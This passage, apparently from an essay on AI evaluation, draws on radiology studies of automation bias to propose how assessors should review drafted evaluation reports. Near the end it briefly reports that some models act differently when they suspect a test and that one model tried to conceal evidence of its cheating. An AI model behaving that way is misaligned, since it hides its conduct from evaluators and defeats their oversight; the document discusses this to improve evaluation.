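| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even very experienced radiologists misread more than half of the mammograms for which the AI suggested a wrong rating. AuntMinnie's *Breast radiologists impacted by automation bias when using AI* reports that inexperienced readers were also less confident in their own ratings and more likely to follow the AI when it rated an image as more suspicious than it was.

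The radiologists always saw a suggestion, so part of the difference between the columns may come from correct suggestions helping them. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports a smaller experiment in which nine readers checked 20 brain scans for aneurysms (bulges in an artery), once with AI markings and once without. Some of the markings were false alarms. On those scans, inexperienced readers saw nothing unusual in 19 of 30 readings without the markings but in only 7 of 30 with them. For moderately experienced readers the number fell from 18 to 14, and for very experienced readers it stayed at 19. Thirty readings per group is too few to show that experts are immune to false alarms, particularly given the mammogram results.

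### Reading the draft before the data

These experiments suggest that an assessor who starts with a finished draft will miss some errors she would have caught on her own. If the draft rates a model's hacking skill as a beginner's, she is likely to read the transcripts with that rating in mind. Seniority may protect her less than it protects a radiologist who has read thousands of mammograms, because an expert on cyberattacks can still be new to a particular test.

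The evidence is indirect because the radiologists thought the suggestions came from a machine, and an assessor might be more or less skeptical of a junior colleague she knows. *Augmentation or erosion?* raises the concern that fluent, confident prose could worsen the bias, but notes that none of the studies it identified had tested this directly.

The second reader in the six-step workflow writes a conclusion before seeing the assessor's. The assessor could likewise write a provisional conclusion from the scores and a sample of transcripts before opening the draft. If the draft then changed her mind, she would have to say which evidence changed it. Johnson's experiment offers some support for having the expert go first, because residents who heard the expert's interpretation and then dictated freely scored above 90 for accuracy.

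Reading the evidence before the draft uses up some of the time the draft was supposed to save. The radiologists who worked from GPT-4's drafts were faster because most of the text was already there. An organization with many routine reports might require a blind first reading only for new tests and for a random sample of the rest. The sample would show how often the assessor's own view differed from the draft.

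An evaluator could also measure the problem by giving assessors practice drafts with known mistakes, such as a success that came from a leaked password or a score copied from the wrong test condition, and counting how many they caught. The evaluator would have to keep these drafts separate from real reports. Dratsch also suggested showing readers how confident the system was. A drafter could similarly mark the entries she was unsure of.

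### Where the comparison breaks down

The medical studies apply best to the first layer of an evaluation report and less well to risk conclusions. Writing a methods section from a trial plan is much like writing one from test records, and if prompts help medical students, they probably help junior AI evaluators too.

Radiology has settled categories, so Dratsch and colleagues knew the right BI-RADS category for each mammogram and could identify 12 suggestions as wrong. Johnson took her grading criteria from a survey of 85 neuroscience faculty members, who could say what a report on a suspected stroke should contain. AI evaluators, by contrast, often write about tests less than a year old, and experts disagree about what the results mean for risk.

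Doctors also find out later whether they were right. Johnson and colleagues checked reports against diagnoses based on at least six months of follow-up or on tissue samples. In *Patient recalls associated with resident-to-attending radiology report discrepancies*, Son, Hong and colleagues (2022) traced the patient's outcome in 686 of 759 cases where a resident and an attending had disagreed. An AI evaluator can check a forecast of a model's abilities in this way, as METR's extrapolation for OpenAI's models showed, but can rarely check a judgment about catastrophe. If one assessor puts the risk of catastrophe in the coming year at 0.1% and another puts it at 1%, they expect a year without one with 99.9% and 99% probability, so when such a year passes, their employer learns almost nothing about who is the better judge.

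An attending radiologist can look at the same scan the resident saw, but an assessor of an AI model may face hundreds of long transcripts and have to rely on someone else's selection. The raw evidence can also be misleading, because a model, unlike a tumor, may change its behavior when it is examined. Some models show signs of suspecting a test, and GPT-5.6 Sol tried to conceal evidence of its cheating.

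An AI evaluator may also publish too few reports to test whether a template reduces errors. The Toronto hospital interpreted thousands of images in six months, while an evaluator may publish only a few dozen reports in several years. If 5.6% of an evaluator's reports had a serious error and a template halved that rate, a trial would need about 800 reports with the template and 800 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement.

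Counting errors in individual findings would need far fewer reports, and COBWEB shows how to do it with a small staff. An institute could give 40 drafters the records of old evaluations whose errors it already knew, provide prompts for a random half of the sections, and have experts score the results without knowing which sections had prompts. It could test assessors in a similar way by randomizing whether they saw the draft or the data first.
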